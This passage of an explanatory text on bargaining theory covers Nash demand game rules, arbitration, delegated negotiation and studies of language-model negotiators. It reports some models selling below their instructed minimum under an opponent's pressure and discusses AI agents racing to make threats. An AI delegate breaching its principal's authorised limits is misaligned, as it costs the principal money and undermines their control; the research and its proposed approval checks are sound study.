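- If everyone demands more than an equal share, the highest demand does not earn more than the lowest.

Paying the player who demands less first meets all five conditions. Imposing an equal split breaks the second, because players who demanded 20 and 90 would each get 50.

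The rule can still produce harsh results when players miscalculate. Demands of 98 and 99 yield 98 and 2, although one player was hardly greedier than the other. Rachmilevitch softens this with a number *λ* between 0 and 1. If the higher demand is a fraction *z* of the total, the player who made it gets the fraction

*λz*/(1 + *z*)

and the other player gets the rest. If that would give the other player more than they demanded, the original rule applies instead.

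| *λ* | Payoffs from demands of 98 and 99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 75 and 25 |
| 0.9 | 55 and 45 |
| 1 | 50 and 50 |

For any *λ* below 1, two demands of 50 remain the only equilibrium. When *λ* is exactly 1, the penalty for clashing demands disappears, but so does the pressure to demand less, and two demands of 100 become an equilibrium again. A designer worried about honest mistakes would want *λ* just below 1. However, the incentive to undercut a very greedy opponent is then small, and real players might ignore it.

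Under all of these rules, a clash wastes nothing. In 2001, Nejat Anbarci proposed a rule that keeps a penalty, which grows with the size of the clash. If two players dividing 100 demand 60 and 50, the first leaves the second 40, which is 80% of the second's demand. The first player therefore gets 80% of their own demand, or 48. The second leaves the first 50, which is five-sixths of the first's demand, and so gets five-sixths of 50, or about 42.

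About 10 of the 100 is lost. The first player would have done better by asking for 50, but the opponent gets slightly more than by accepting 40, so 60–40 is not an equilibrium. The same calculation for other demands leaves 50–50 as the only equilibrium. The players lose very little when their demands exceed the total by one unit.

These rules treat an equal split of the money as the right answer. A designer who thought 60–40 was right could first pay the player whose demand exceeded their share by the smaller proportion, but would still have to choose what share each player was entitled to.

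### Letting an arbiter choose a demand

Arbiters often settle disputes by splitting the difference between the two sides' offers. According to Anbarci, Rong and Roy's *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, this has a "chilling effect" on negotiation. If two sides are dividing 100, and one demands 60 and the other 50, the halfway point gives the first side 55. If the first side demanded 100 instead, it would get 75. The other side has the same incentive, so neither concedes anything before arbitration.

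In 1966, Carl Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbiter must choose one side's offer without changing it. An extreme offer is risky if the arbiter is likely to choose the fairer offer. If the arbiter chooses at random, an extreme offer is as likely to win as a modest one, so something else has to discourage extreme offers.

Anbarci and Boyd (2011), in *Nash demand game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, studied a rule that combines random choice with a risk of complete breakdown. If the demands clash, one of the two is selected at random and carried out with probability *p*. Otherwise both players get their disagreement payoffs, which are zero here.

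Suppose the players expect to agree, and one of them would get *s*. The most that player could possibly demand is *m*. A player who demands *m* instead causes a clash. If each demand is equally likely to be chosen, the player gets *m* with probability *p*/2, and *s* with probability *p*/2, because the other player's demand still leaves *s*. Agreeing is at least as good if

*s* ≥ (*p*/2)(*m* + *s*), or equivalently *s*/*m* ≥ *p*/(2 − *p*).

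When two people divide 100, *m* is 100 for both.

| Chance that a demand is carried out after a clash | Shares possible in an agreement | Average payoff if both demand 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 100 | 0 |
| 25% | 14 to 86 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 33 to 67 | 25 |
| 67% | 50 only | 33 |
| 90% | none | 45 |

A moderate chance of rescue rules out very unequal agreements. A chance above two-thirds rules out all agreements, and both players demand everything. At *p* = 90%, they then average 45 each, less than the 50 each they could have agreed on if rescue had been less likely. Both players demanding 100 is also an equilibrium at every lower *p*, so the rule does not eliminate the worst outcome. Anbarci and Feltovich tested the game in 2012, and Anbarci and colleagues report that the experiment confirmed that agreement disappears at very high values of *p*.

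Under this condition, an agreement fails once *p* is too high for the player with the smaller fraction *s*/*m*. As *p* rises, the last agreement to fail is therefore the efficient one that gives both players the same fraction of the most they could get. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and Anbarci and Boyd found that the most robust equilibrium always leads to it.

In the earlier example, where a rule caps the first player's share at 60, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is 37.5 and 62.5, which gives each player 62.5% of their maximum. Players can sustain it until *p* reaches about 77%. The Nash solution, 50–50, fails when *p* is above 67%, because 50 is half of the second player's maximum. The cap matters under this procedure because it limits what the first player could win from a clash.

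### An arbiter who may not come

In Anbarci and Boyd's game, players have the same chance of avoiding breakdown whether their demands exceed what is available by 1 or by 100. Anbarci and colleagues make this chance fall as the demands move further apart. If an arbiter comes, the arbiter chooses the first player's demand with probability *q* and the second player's otherwise. The players know *q*, but not which of them the arbiter favours.

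In one version for dividing 100, the chance of arbitration after demands that exceed the total by *e* is

(1 − (*e*/100)²)^*n*.

A higher *n* makes help less likely for any given clash. If *q* is one half, the equilibrium is as follows.

| *n* | Chance of arbitration if demands total 150 | Each player's demand | Risk of breakdown in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70.7 | 17% |
| 5 | 24% | 55.0 | 5% |
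| 50 | almost 0% | 50.5 | 0.5% |

The players always clash, but only slightly when *n* is high. With *n* = 5, both demand 55. The arbiter comes 95% of the time and gives 55 to one player and 45 to the other. As *n* rises, the demands approach the Nash solution. If the players think the arbiter is 60% likely to favour the first player, the demands approach a 60–40 split instead.

Anbarci and colleagues conclude that a very small chance of arbitration by someone whose bias is completely unknown can lead parties to an efficient deal. They cite the 2011 strike at the airline Qantas, which the Australian government unexpectedly sent to arbitration. A union leader said it was the first such intervention he knew of in the country's history.

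The chance of arbitration must be small for serious clashes, but it must fall slowly at first. Anbarci and colleagues give another plausible-looking formula under which it drops to about one half as soon as demands exceed an equal split. Every division of the money is then an equilibrium again, and so are two demands of 100. A government therefore can't meet both conditions just by intervening rarely and unpredictably.

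An arbiter's bias is also hard to keep unknown. Anbarci and colleagues cite a 1987 finding that employers won only about a third of final-offer decisions in New Jersey. Arbitrators may have sympathized with workers, or employers may have made less reasonable offers. The US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service lets the parties take turns crossing names off a list of seven arbitrators, which gives each side some protection against an arbitrator it considers hostile.

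### When does a second chance help?

The rules can also let players try again after their demands clash. If two people demand 60 and 50 because they follow different conventions, a second round lets them correct the mistake. But players who know they will get a second round may take more risks in the first.

In the mixed equilibrium where players demand either 30 or 70, they clash in a third of meetings. If they can try again without limit, but each repetition reduces the value of the money by 10%, a player who demands 70 and clashes still expects 27 from trying again. The two demands are then equally good only if the other player demands 30 with probability 3/43, or 7%, instead of 43%. The players therefore clash in 87% of rounds. They eventually agree, but each still expects only 30, because the delay cancels the gain from the extra chances.

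In Rasmusen's toughness model, players who can resume talks do better than players who get only one attempt, even though they fail more often in any one round. Counting failed rounds would therefore be a poor way to judge whether letting players resume talks helps.

A second chance discourages greed better if the player who asked for too much loses more by using it. Brams and Taylor proposed a version in which each player, after a clash, either keeps their own demand or adopts the other's. If the demands are 60 and 50, the first player can still get a deal by adopting 50. A player who demands 50 can therefore count on getting it, and equal division is the only outcome left once inferior strategies are eliminated.

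*Implementing egalitarianism in a class of Nash demand games* (2018) lets only the player who demanded more revise. If that player's demand was *x*, cutting it to 100 − *x* makes a deal certain, and leaving it unchanged makes breakdown certain. Between these two points, the chance of a deal rises steadily with the size of the cut.

A player who opened with 80 does best by lowering the demand to 40, which succeeds two-thirds of the time and earns about 27 on average. Opening with 50 would have been much better. When the players divide a fixed sum of money, however, it is also an equilibrium for both to open with 100. One player, chosen at random, then cuts the demand to 50, and the deal fails half the time.

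This procedure becomes less effective in larger groups. A player who opens with 100 and then cuts the demand to 50 has a 50% chance of getting it, for an average of 25. With four players, an equal share is also 25, so this move gains nothing. With five, an equal share is only 20, so a player does better by being the greediest. Equal division is therefore an equilibrium for up to four players but not for more.

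Second chances can also work even if nobody uses them. In Dutta's model of repeated rounds, nobody backs down and incurs the penalty, because anyone who was going to concede would have done better to make the compatible demand in the first place. The players either agree exactly or both hold firm and go to the next round, which they can do only for a limited time.

In *Rewarding moderate behavior in a dynamic Nash Demand Game* (2020), a player can reject an offer, and the game then starts again after a delay of one period. If equal payoffs produce the largest total, the only equilibrium is for the players to agree on them immediately.

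Repetition also eases a problem in Nash's original theory, which relied on an umpire to make players carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, object that players whose demands clash could be "held perpetually to threats they would both prefer not to carry out". They give a precise version of Nash's smoothing argument, then apply the same reasoning to a game that continues indefinitely and lets players sign contracts. In this game, a clash leads to new demands instead of a permanent strike or feud, so enforcing the threats is much less of a problem.

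In the long game, if players' demands do not depend on past rounds, the outcome again approaches the Nash solution as the smoothing shrinks, regardless of how patient either player is. In Dutta's model, by contrast, patience affects the division, so a designer who allows repeated talks also influences who gets more.

### What the designer must know and enforce

Most of these procedures require the designer to know how much there is to divide. Final-offer arbitration requires less information because the arbiter only has to carry out one of two proposals, but the parties must still know which proposals are feasible. Rules that punish the greedier player also require a common scale for comparing demands, such as money, which Nash's utilities don't provide.

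If the parties' valuations are private, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what any change of rules can achieve. An umpire cannot split the gain from a sale equally without knowing what the object is worth to each side. New rules are therefore most useful when the parties know how much there is to divide but cannot coordinate on a division.

The designer must also be able to enforce the result. A player who demanded 99 and receives 2 will want to leave, and a state that expects more from war than from an arbiter's award may fight. Participants have to accept the procedure before they know what they will receive, or someone has to make them comply afterwards.

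Enforcing a breakdown may be even harder. If *p*, the chance that the arbiter steps in after a clash, is set at two-thirds in Anbarci and Boyd's game, both players must get nothing in a third of clashes, even though both would then beg the arbiter to step in. If they expect the arbiter to give way, the true *p* is close to 1 and both will demand everything. The Indian Council of Arbitration gives its registrar "absolute discretion" to accept or reject an application, so the parties cannot be sure of getting help. But if they expect the registrar to be sympathetic and accept, they still have little reason to moderate their demands.

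## What changes when someone else negotiates for you?

Suppose two companies can share 100 units of profit from a joint project, and each sends a delegate with orders to accept no less than 60. The delegates can't agree, however long they talk, because their minimums total 120. The companies caused the clash when they gave the orders, before the delegates met.

The companies are the principals, the parties whose interests are at stake. If their delegates follow orders strictly, the principals are playing the Nash demand game, with their instructions as the demands. The main difference is that delegates who can talk can divide any remainder instead of wasting it. For example, minimums of 40 and 50 out of 100 units leave 10 for the delegates to divide.

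### Who sees the instructions, and when

If the first company announces its minimum of 60 before the second has instructed its delegate, the second does best to tell its delegate to accept 40. If the first company gives the same order in secret, the second cannot respond to it, so acting first brings no advantage. Publishing the orders does not help once both are final. If they are incompatible, both companies know that the talks will fail but cannot prevent it.

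If the companies can revise their orders, however, deadlocked delegates can ask for new instructions, and either company can save the deal by accepting 40. Each would rather the other did so, so the companies are playing a game of Chicken, and the delegates only relay their decisions.

A principal may want a delegate who cannot get new instructions during the negotiation. One way Schelling described to strengthen a commitment is to give the delegate instructions that are visibly hard to change. A legislature can bind a government's negotiators this way, and a principal can do it by sending a messenger too far away to receive new orders before the deadline.

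A party can also use a delegate with different incentives, such as an insurance company. Suppose suing over a damaged car would cost 500 and bring in 400. A driver who threatens to sue is probably bluffing, since she would lose 100. Her insurer would lose the same 100, but it handles many claims and wants people to believe its threats in future. The other side therefore has more reason to settle with the insurer than with the driver.

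In *Observable Contracts* (1991), Chaim Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Ehud Kalai showed that principals who publicly fix how they will pay their delegates can support efficient outcomes that they could not reach by playing for themselves. In the example of the two companies, the first could promise its delegate a bonus only for securing at least 60, and the second could promise one only for securing at least 40. Both delegates then have a good reason to agree on 60–40.

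But bonuses at 70 and 30 would work just as well, so the companies still have to choose compatible targets. If both set a target of 60, at most one delegate can earn a bonus, and the other gains nothing by giving way. The published contracts must also be the real ones. If the first company could secretly tell its delegate to accept 40, the second would have little reason to believe the target of 60.

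### When the delegate knows more than the principal

Principals also use delegates because delegates learn things during the talks. But a delegate may want something different from the principal, such as a quick deal, so the principal has to decide how much freedom to give the delegate.

In the earlier example of a seller and a buyer whose limit could be anything from 0 to 100, the seller's best fixed price was 50, which earned 25 on average. Now suppose she sends a delegate who can discover the buyer's limit, *v*, and she sets a minimum price, *m*. If *v* is at least *m*, the delegate sells at

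*m* + *f*(*v* − *m*),

where *f* is the fraction of the available gap that the delegate wins for her. A delegate who earns a flat fee for every sale has no reason to ask for more than the minimum, so *f* is 0. A perfectly loyal and skilful delegate charges the buyer's full limit, so *f* is 1.

Averaging this price over all buyers, and counting refused sales as zero, shows that the seller earns most by setting

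*m* = 100(1 − *f*)/(2 − *f*).

| Fraction of the gap the delegate wins | Best minimum | Worthwhile sales lost | Seller's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 50% | 33 | 33% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 | 17% | 42 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 50 |

If the delegate only wants to close the sale, the minimum works like a fixed price, and half of all sales fail. The seller should give a better delegate a lower minimum, which also makes breakdown less likely. The example treats *f* as fixed, but a buyer who knows that the delegate has room to concede will try harder to hide his own limit, which makes *f* smaller.

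### What do language models demand?

Some companies already use software to negotiate for them. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions Walmart's chatbots, which negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and a bot that haggles with customers of the clothing retailer ASOS. Newer systems use large language models, which can follow written instructions and argue in ordinary language.

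The most direct evidence on what these models demand comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games, including a Nash demand game over 100 tokens. Most of the games lasted ten rounds, and the models could see what had happened in earlier rounds.

Models from Anthropic demanded between 32% and 41% of the tokens on average, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models bargained with each other, most of their average demands were between 32% and 51%. The students in Berlin demanded about half when neither player was likely to see the other's demand.

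Affonso does not report how often the demands clashed, and we can't calculate it from the averages. Two copies of a model that always demands 40 never clash. If the model instead demands 20 half the time and 60 half the time, its average is still 40, but two copies choosing independently clash in a quarter of rounds. The low averages suggest, though, that many models left tokens unclaimed.

The models were also cautious in other risky games, including Chicken. Affonso's index of risk-taking, based on how often a model chose the risky option, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. Two such models will rarely crash, but a tougher opponent can exploit them. Suppose a delegate chooses between demands of 30 and 70, picks 30 in 91% of meetings, and splits any remainder equally with its opponent. The opponent earns about 64 on average by demanding 70 but only about 48 by demanding 30.

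A model's general willingness to cooperate is a poor guide to how much it will demand. In games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. Cooperation rates can also change between versions, and those of OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases. A principal should therefore retest a delegate after an upgrade.

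These results describe how the models play by default. Affonso gave them no system prompt, the standing instructions that a principal would normally write. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, faced only scripted opponents and played each one once. Only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other. The paper also needs independent checking, because it reports 51,906 trials in total but about 54,560 for just one of its two parts.

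### Two copies of the same model

Two principals may well choose the same model as their delegate. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) tested whether separate copies of a model can coordinate without communicating. They told each copy that the other player was running the same model, and the copies played each game once. The games included Chicken and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The demand game was not tested.

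In one example, two copies both chose option A, which gave one of them 3 and the other 2. If they had followed the mixed equilibrium, each would have earned 1.2 on average, because their choices would often have failed to match.

Sinishaw and colleagues scored the models from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best. A score of 0 meant the copies did as well as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, which is a low standard. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint result in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The 11 smaller open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, did much worse, and most of them scored near 0 in Chicken.

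Several of the smaller models did worst when the players had to choose different actions. Identical copies with identical information tend to make the same choice, which was the wrong one here. In the demand game, this tendency would lead to a deal if both copies demand 50, but to breakdown if both demand 60.

Good results between copies of the same model are also weak evidence about how different models will play each other. Two copies of one model might always give 60 to Player 1, and two copies of another might always give 60 to Player 2. If the two models meet, they can clash like a buyer and a seller from cities with opposite conventions.

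In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern when they asked more than 20 models to pick the same answer to a question without communicating. Models from one family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group. Overall, the models often matched or outperformed people, but they did worse when the obvious answer depended on cultural knowledge. Telling them to pick the most culturally relevant option largely corrected this.

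Longer reasoning did not help. When Aharon and colleagues let the model GPT-oss-120B reason longer, it often produced an elaborate argument and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in a randomly ordered list. A delegate that reasons longer is therefore not necessarily better at guessing what another delegate will consider obvious.

These were games of pure coordination, in which the players had no conflict over which answer to choose. The human experiments with discs and labels showed how quickly a focal point stops helping players coordinate when it favours one of them. Success at matching answers is therefore weak evidence that two models would agree on who gets 60 and who gets 40.

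### Do models respect their limits?

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to real delegation. They gave a buyer model and a seller model private limits and let them exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds. Five models from 2025 played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of these, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so no deal could satisfy both.

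When a deal was possible, the models usually reached one. Their average success rates ranged from 86% (Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer) to 98% (OpenAI's o3 as a buyer). In Chatterjee and Samuelson's linear equilibrium, sealed bids complete 56% of worthwhile trades. These rates are not directly comparable, because the models could talk, made repeated offers and had limits drawn from different ranges.

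The high rates don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem either, because the theorem concerns equilibrium and these models were not all playing best responses. A principal who sent Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer obtained 21% of the possible gains on average, counting failed talks as zero, but would have obtained 46% by sending o3 against the same opponents.

Tough bargaining did not always cause breakdown. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. It won 77% of the gains in the deals it made and reached a deal in 96% of the cases where one was possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it had the smallest share and the fewest deals. An extreme opening offer is much less risky than an extreme demand in Nash's game, because the delegate can still lower it.

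The models were less reliable when the limits were incompatible and they should have walked away. Under pressure from o3, a strong buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, although their instructions forbade it. Two copies of o3 negotiating with each other never made such a deal.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in 1,800 price negotiations each. All except the older GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in more than 93% of the negotiations where one was possible. When the limits were incompatible, only Qwen3.6-Plus ever agreed to a deal, in about 0.2% of cases.

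The opponent in these negotiations was a simulation that followed fixed rules and generally moved towards its own limit as the talks went on. It used another language model only to put its decisions into words. This made the comparison between models fair, but the results do not show what happens when two stubborn delegates negotiate with each other, or how well the newer models resist a persuasive opponent.

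Even this opponent's wording could influence the models. All 13 got less when its messages gave reliable clues to its attitude than when they were uninformative. The difference ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points of the available gains, and for four of the models it could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the models to concede too much.

Judging delegates by how well they respect limits can be misleading when the limits aren't real. In both studies they were real, so refusing a deal outside them was always correct. But the companies in the opening example would get nothing without a deal, and their minimums of 60 are only what they hope to get. If both delegates obeyed those minimums, they would reach no deal and the companies would lose the whole 100. When principals exaggerate their limits, more obedient delegates make breakdown more likely.

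Training can also give a model the wrong priorities, much as a flat fee can for a human delegate. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models, first to imitate recorded negotiations and then to earn rewards by bargaining with GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. The second stage restored the number of deals but gave back some of the increase in share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish sensibly refusing a deal from accepting a bad one.

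### How do people and models compare?

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and no group mixed people and models. Players had different private values for most colours, so trade could benefit everyone.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the maximum possible gain and the language models up to 62%. GPT-4o did about as well as people overall, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. A program written for the game did best, reaching up to 80% of the maximum across the versions.

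The totals were similar, but the players bargained differently. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that gave the other players a good deal, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but other people refused them more often. The special program made selfish proposals that were often refused, yet it still gained the most because, unlike a player in the demand game, it could try again.

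Both models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The result is still a useful warning about how to evaluate delegates, because those with the same average gains can behave very differently. A cautious delegate that does well against copies of itself may do badly against a person or a tougher program.

In Osaka, Fu and colleagues had people bargain with a person or a GPT-based AI agent. In each of ten rounds, a participant had to agree with a new partner on how to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse and make a counter-offer, and the first could then make a final offer. With each delay, points lost 40% of their value for the first player and 60% for the second.

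Theory predicts that self-interested players will agree on 84–16 at once. In the final stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would be worth 60 one stage earlier. The second player's counter-offer must therefore give the first player 60, leaving the second player 40. Those 40 points are worth 16 in the opening stage, so the first player offers 16 and keeps 84.

People offered more to other people than to the AI agent, but they were about equally willing to accept unfair offers from either. In a third version, the agent's earnings could affect another participant's payment. People then became more willing to accept the agent's unfair offers and reached agreement sooner, but they did not offer the agent significantly more.

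The third version is the closest to delegation, since a commercial delegate usually bargains for someone. Its results suggest that opponents will refuse fewer offers if they know a person stands to benefit. This might not work for a large company, whose shareholders may attract less sympathy than a fellow participant. Experiments have also produced conflicting results about how people treat machines. In a 2025 study cited by Fu and colleagues, people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from humans.

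### Setting the minimum

A principal who instructs a delegate has to choose a minimum without knowing the other side's. Suppose the other delegate's minimum is equally likely to be 30, 50 or 70, and the delegates split anything left over equally. The principal gets nothing without a deal.

| Instruction | Other minimum is 30 | Other minimum is 50 | Other minimum is 70 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
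| Accept no less than 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Accept no less than 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 37 |
| Accept no less than 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Start at 50, but drop to 30 if the talks fail | 60 | 50 | 30 | 47 |

The lowest fixed minimum does best here because it never causes a clash. An order to accept no less than 50 fails in a third of negotiations, even though it sounds fair. A higher minimum could do better with other odds. If the other side's minimum were 30 half the time and 50 otherwise, an order to accept no less than 50 would average 55, compared with 45 for a minimum of 30.

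The best minimum to set also depends on the delegate's skill. As sellers in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, o3 won 77% of the gap between the two sides' limits and DeepSeek-V3 won about 50%. If these shares held in the earlier example, the seller should set her delegate a minimum of about 19 for o3 and 34 for DeepSeek-V3. They might not, because a model's opening price and concessions may depend on the minimum it receives.

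The wording of the principal's instructions can also make a difference. Aharon and colleagues tested this in a game much like the experiments with discs on a table. Each player assigned every disc to themselves or to the other player. If both players assigned a disc to the same player, that player received its value. Otherwise, both were penalized 20% of its value. The researchers matched two versions of GPT-oss with choices students had made in an earlier study, and varied the model's prompt.

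| Prompt | GPT-oss-20B | Human opponent | GPT-oss-120B | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 29.9 | 18.1 | 29.1 | 32.9 |
| Ordinary | 28.5 | 18.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Greedy | 25.3 | 15.0 | 27.3 | 31.5 |

The greedy prompt reduced the average payoffs of the two models and their opponents. The students had already made their choices, so they could not respond to the model. An opponent who knew that the delegate had been told to be greedy might give way, as Schelling would expect, so the result applies mainly when the other side does not know the instructions.

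People who write prompts for their AI delegates bring their differences into the negotiation. Qian and colleagues describe an experiment by Alex Imas and others in which people wrote prompts for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly. Two delegates that use the same model may therefore still have incompatible aims.

### Who may change the minimum?

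The last instruction in the first table, to start at 50 and drop to 30 if the talks fail, does best because the other side does not know about it. If opponents with a minimum of 50 learned that the delegate would drop to 30, they could claim that their minimum was 70. The principal's average would then fall from 47 to 40, the same as if the delegate had started at 30. If every opponent made this claim, the average would be 30.

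If opponents could see that a negotiator was strictly bound to a minimum of 50, those who hoped for 70 would settle for 50, unless their own minimum was equally rigid. A principal who cannot find out whether the other side has already committed itself therefore has good reason to keep some way of revising the negotiator's orders.

One option is to give the delegate a target of 50 and keep the true limit of 30 with the principal or in a separate program. The delegate would have to ask before accepting less than 50. It could not reveal a limit it did not know, and a persuasive opponent could not talk it down to 30 without the principal's consent. Software could also block any acceptance below the authorised minimum. This is straightforward if the delegate must submit binding offers separately from its messages, as in Bergemann and colleagues' system.

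The delegate should ask the principal for permission to concede more when the two sides' minimums appear incompatible but a deal might still be better than none. Asking too early invites the opponent to hold out, but waiting too long risks missing the deadline. Consulting the principal also takes up their time, so it makes more sense for a contract worth millions than for a used bicycle. For small purchases, the principal could authorise a final concession in advance.

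Telling the other side that the delegate represents a person may make refusals less likely, as in Osaka. But if the delegate reveals the least that person will accept, the other side may offer no more. Naming the model may also help an opponent, who can practise against copies of it beforehand and learn how it responds to pressure. This is less of a problem for a principal who hires a human lawyer.

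These recommendations rest more on theory than on direct tests. None of the experiments above gave different models exaggerated minimums from separate principals and then measured how often the talks failed. Such a test would be simple to run, and could vary whether the delegates knew each other's instructions and whether they could ask for new ones. It would show how often delegates reach a deal that their principals' instructions had ruled out.

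## Can agents that read each other's commitments avoid a clash?

Two delegates who must each get at least 60 out of 100 cannot reach a deal. Their principals could instead order each delegate to accept 50 if the other has the same orders, and to insist on 60 otherwise. These conditional orders are of little use if the delegates keep them secret, but if both delegates are computer programs, each can read the other's instructions before making a demand.

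### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview with a researcher who studies these games, gives the example of a program that checks whether the other program looks cooperative. A program can respond to anything in the other's text, even whether the fifth character is an "a", though players would have no reason to submit a program that checks this.

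Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) applied the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits a different program instead, the other player's program defects, so switching gains nothing.

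A similar program works in the demand game: "If the other program is identical to this one, demand 60 as the first player or 40 as the second. Otherwise demand 100." Two copies divide the money 60–40, and a player who switches to a different program gets nothing. The same program with other numbers supports 50–50 or 99–1. Tennenholtz proved that a program game has an equilibrium for every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least what they could secure against an opponent trying to minimize their payoff. In the demand game that minimum is zero, because the opponent can demand 100.

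Even two demands of 10 can therefore be an equilibrium. In the ordinary demand game, either player would ask for 90 instead. But a program that asked for 90 here would no longer match the other program, which would then demand 100. Reading each other's programs therefore adds equilibria to a game that already had too many.

The players still have to choose the same equilibrium. If one submits the program for 60–40 and the other submits the program for 40–60, both programs demand 100 because the texts differ, and both players get nothing. Two programs for 50–50 can also clash if one contains an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call these equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to find out what it would do, so that an extra space makes no difference. But two programs that always demand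 60 still clash, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* notes that strategies from different equilibria typically fail to cooperate with each other.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how agents that can read each other's commitments can still clash. Two people send AI assistants to schedule a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Suppose each person thinks the other's assistant will probably insist on its owner's favourite slot unless it meets an assistant that never gives way. Each person then does best to send an assistant that never gives way, so the meeting doesn't happen.

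### Looking first, giving way and thinking alike

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes bargaining between AI systems that can make fully credible conditional commitments and have no private information. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to some or all of its program, prepare further, or open and close channels for learning about the other's commitments. The same reasoning applies to two people, Alice and Bob, who choose programs to bargain for them. With so much information available, it is not obvious why the two sides would ever clash.

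Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own and then demand whatever share it leaves him. But Alice can anticipate this. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a program's demand may depend on whether the other side read it before choosing a program. If Bob read Alice's program first, he probably meant to adapt to it, so her program might demand 80 from an opponent who read it and 50 from one who did not.

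If Bob thinks Alice's program may contain such a clause, looking gets him only 20. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 when the demands are compatible and nothing when they clash, so he does better on average by not looking if the demands are compatible more than 40% of the time. If he also loses 20 in a clash, that threshold rises to 57%, but he may still prefer the risk. The clause works only if Alice can find out whether he looked, for example from a shared server that records who has read which program.

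Bob could instead choose his program without looking and let it give way whenever the demands would clash. Alice's program can detect this too. Suppose one program that Alice might send demands 90 from an opponent that gives way, but only 40 from one that always demands 60. Another always demands 60 itself. Bob's payoffs are then:

| Bob's program | If Alice's program adapts | If Alice's program always demands 60 |
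|---|---|---|
| Demand 60, but give way to avoid a clash | 10 | 40 |
| Always demand 60 | 60 | 0 |

If Bob thinks there is more than a 44% chance that Alice's program adapts, he does better by sending the rigid program. If Alice thinks the same about Bob's, both send rigid programs and their demands total 120, even though each chose sensibly given what they expected.

Finally, Bob might expect Alice to reason as he does. If they were exact copies with the same information, they would make the same demand, and he would have good reason to choose 50. But two agents can follow the same theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a cautious player, both players intend to demand a fair share and expect the other to do the same. If the cautious player defines fairness as equal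 money and the other uses the Nash solution, they would make incompatible demands of 50 and 67.

### Racing to commit

If an early commitment influences the other side, both sides want to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push agents to commit before they have thought carefully. The argument concerns agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, not about how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" because they give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and "bullies" because they threaten others if they expect them to give in.

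Agent A is ahead of agent B in the race to commit if A commits without having learned B's commitment, while B learns of A's before choosing. A can be ahead in this sense even if it commits later in time. Learning more can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, because an agent that discovers the other's commitment may do best to yield. Both would be better off if both studied the problem first, but each has a reason to stop studying early.

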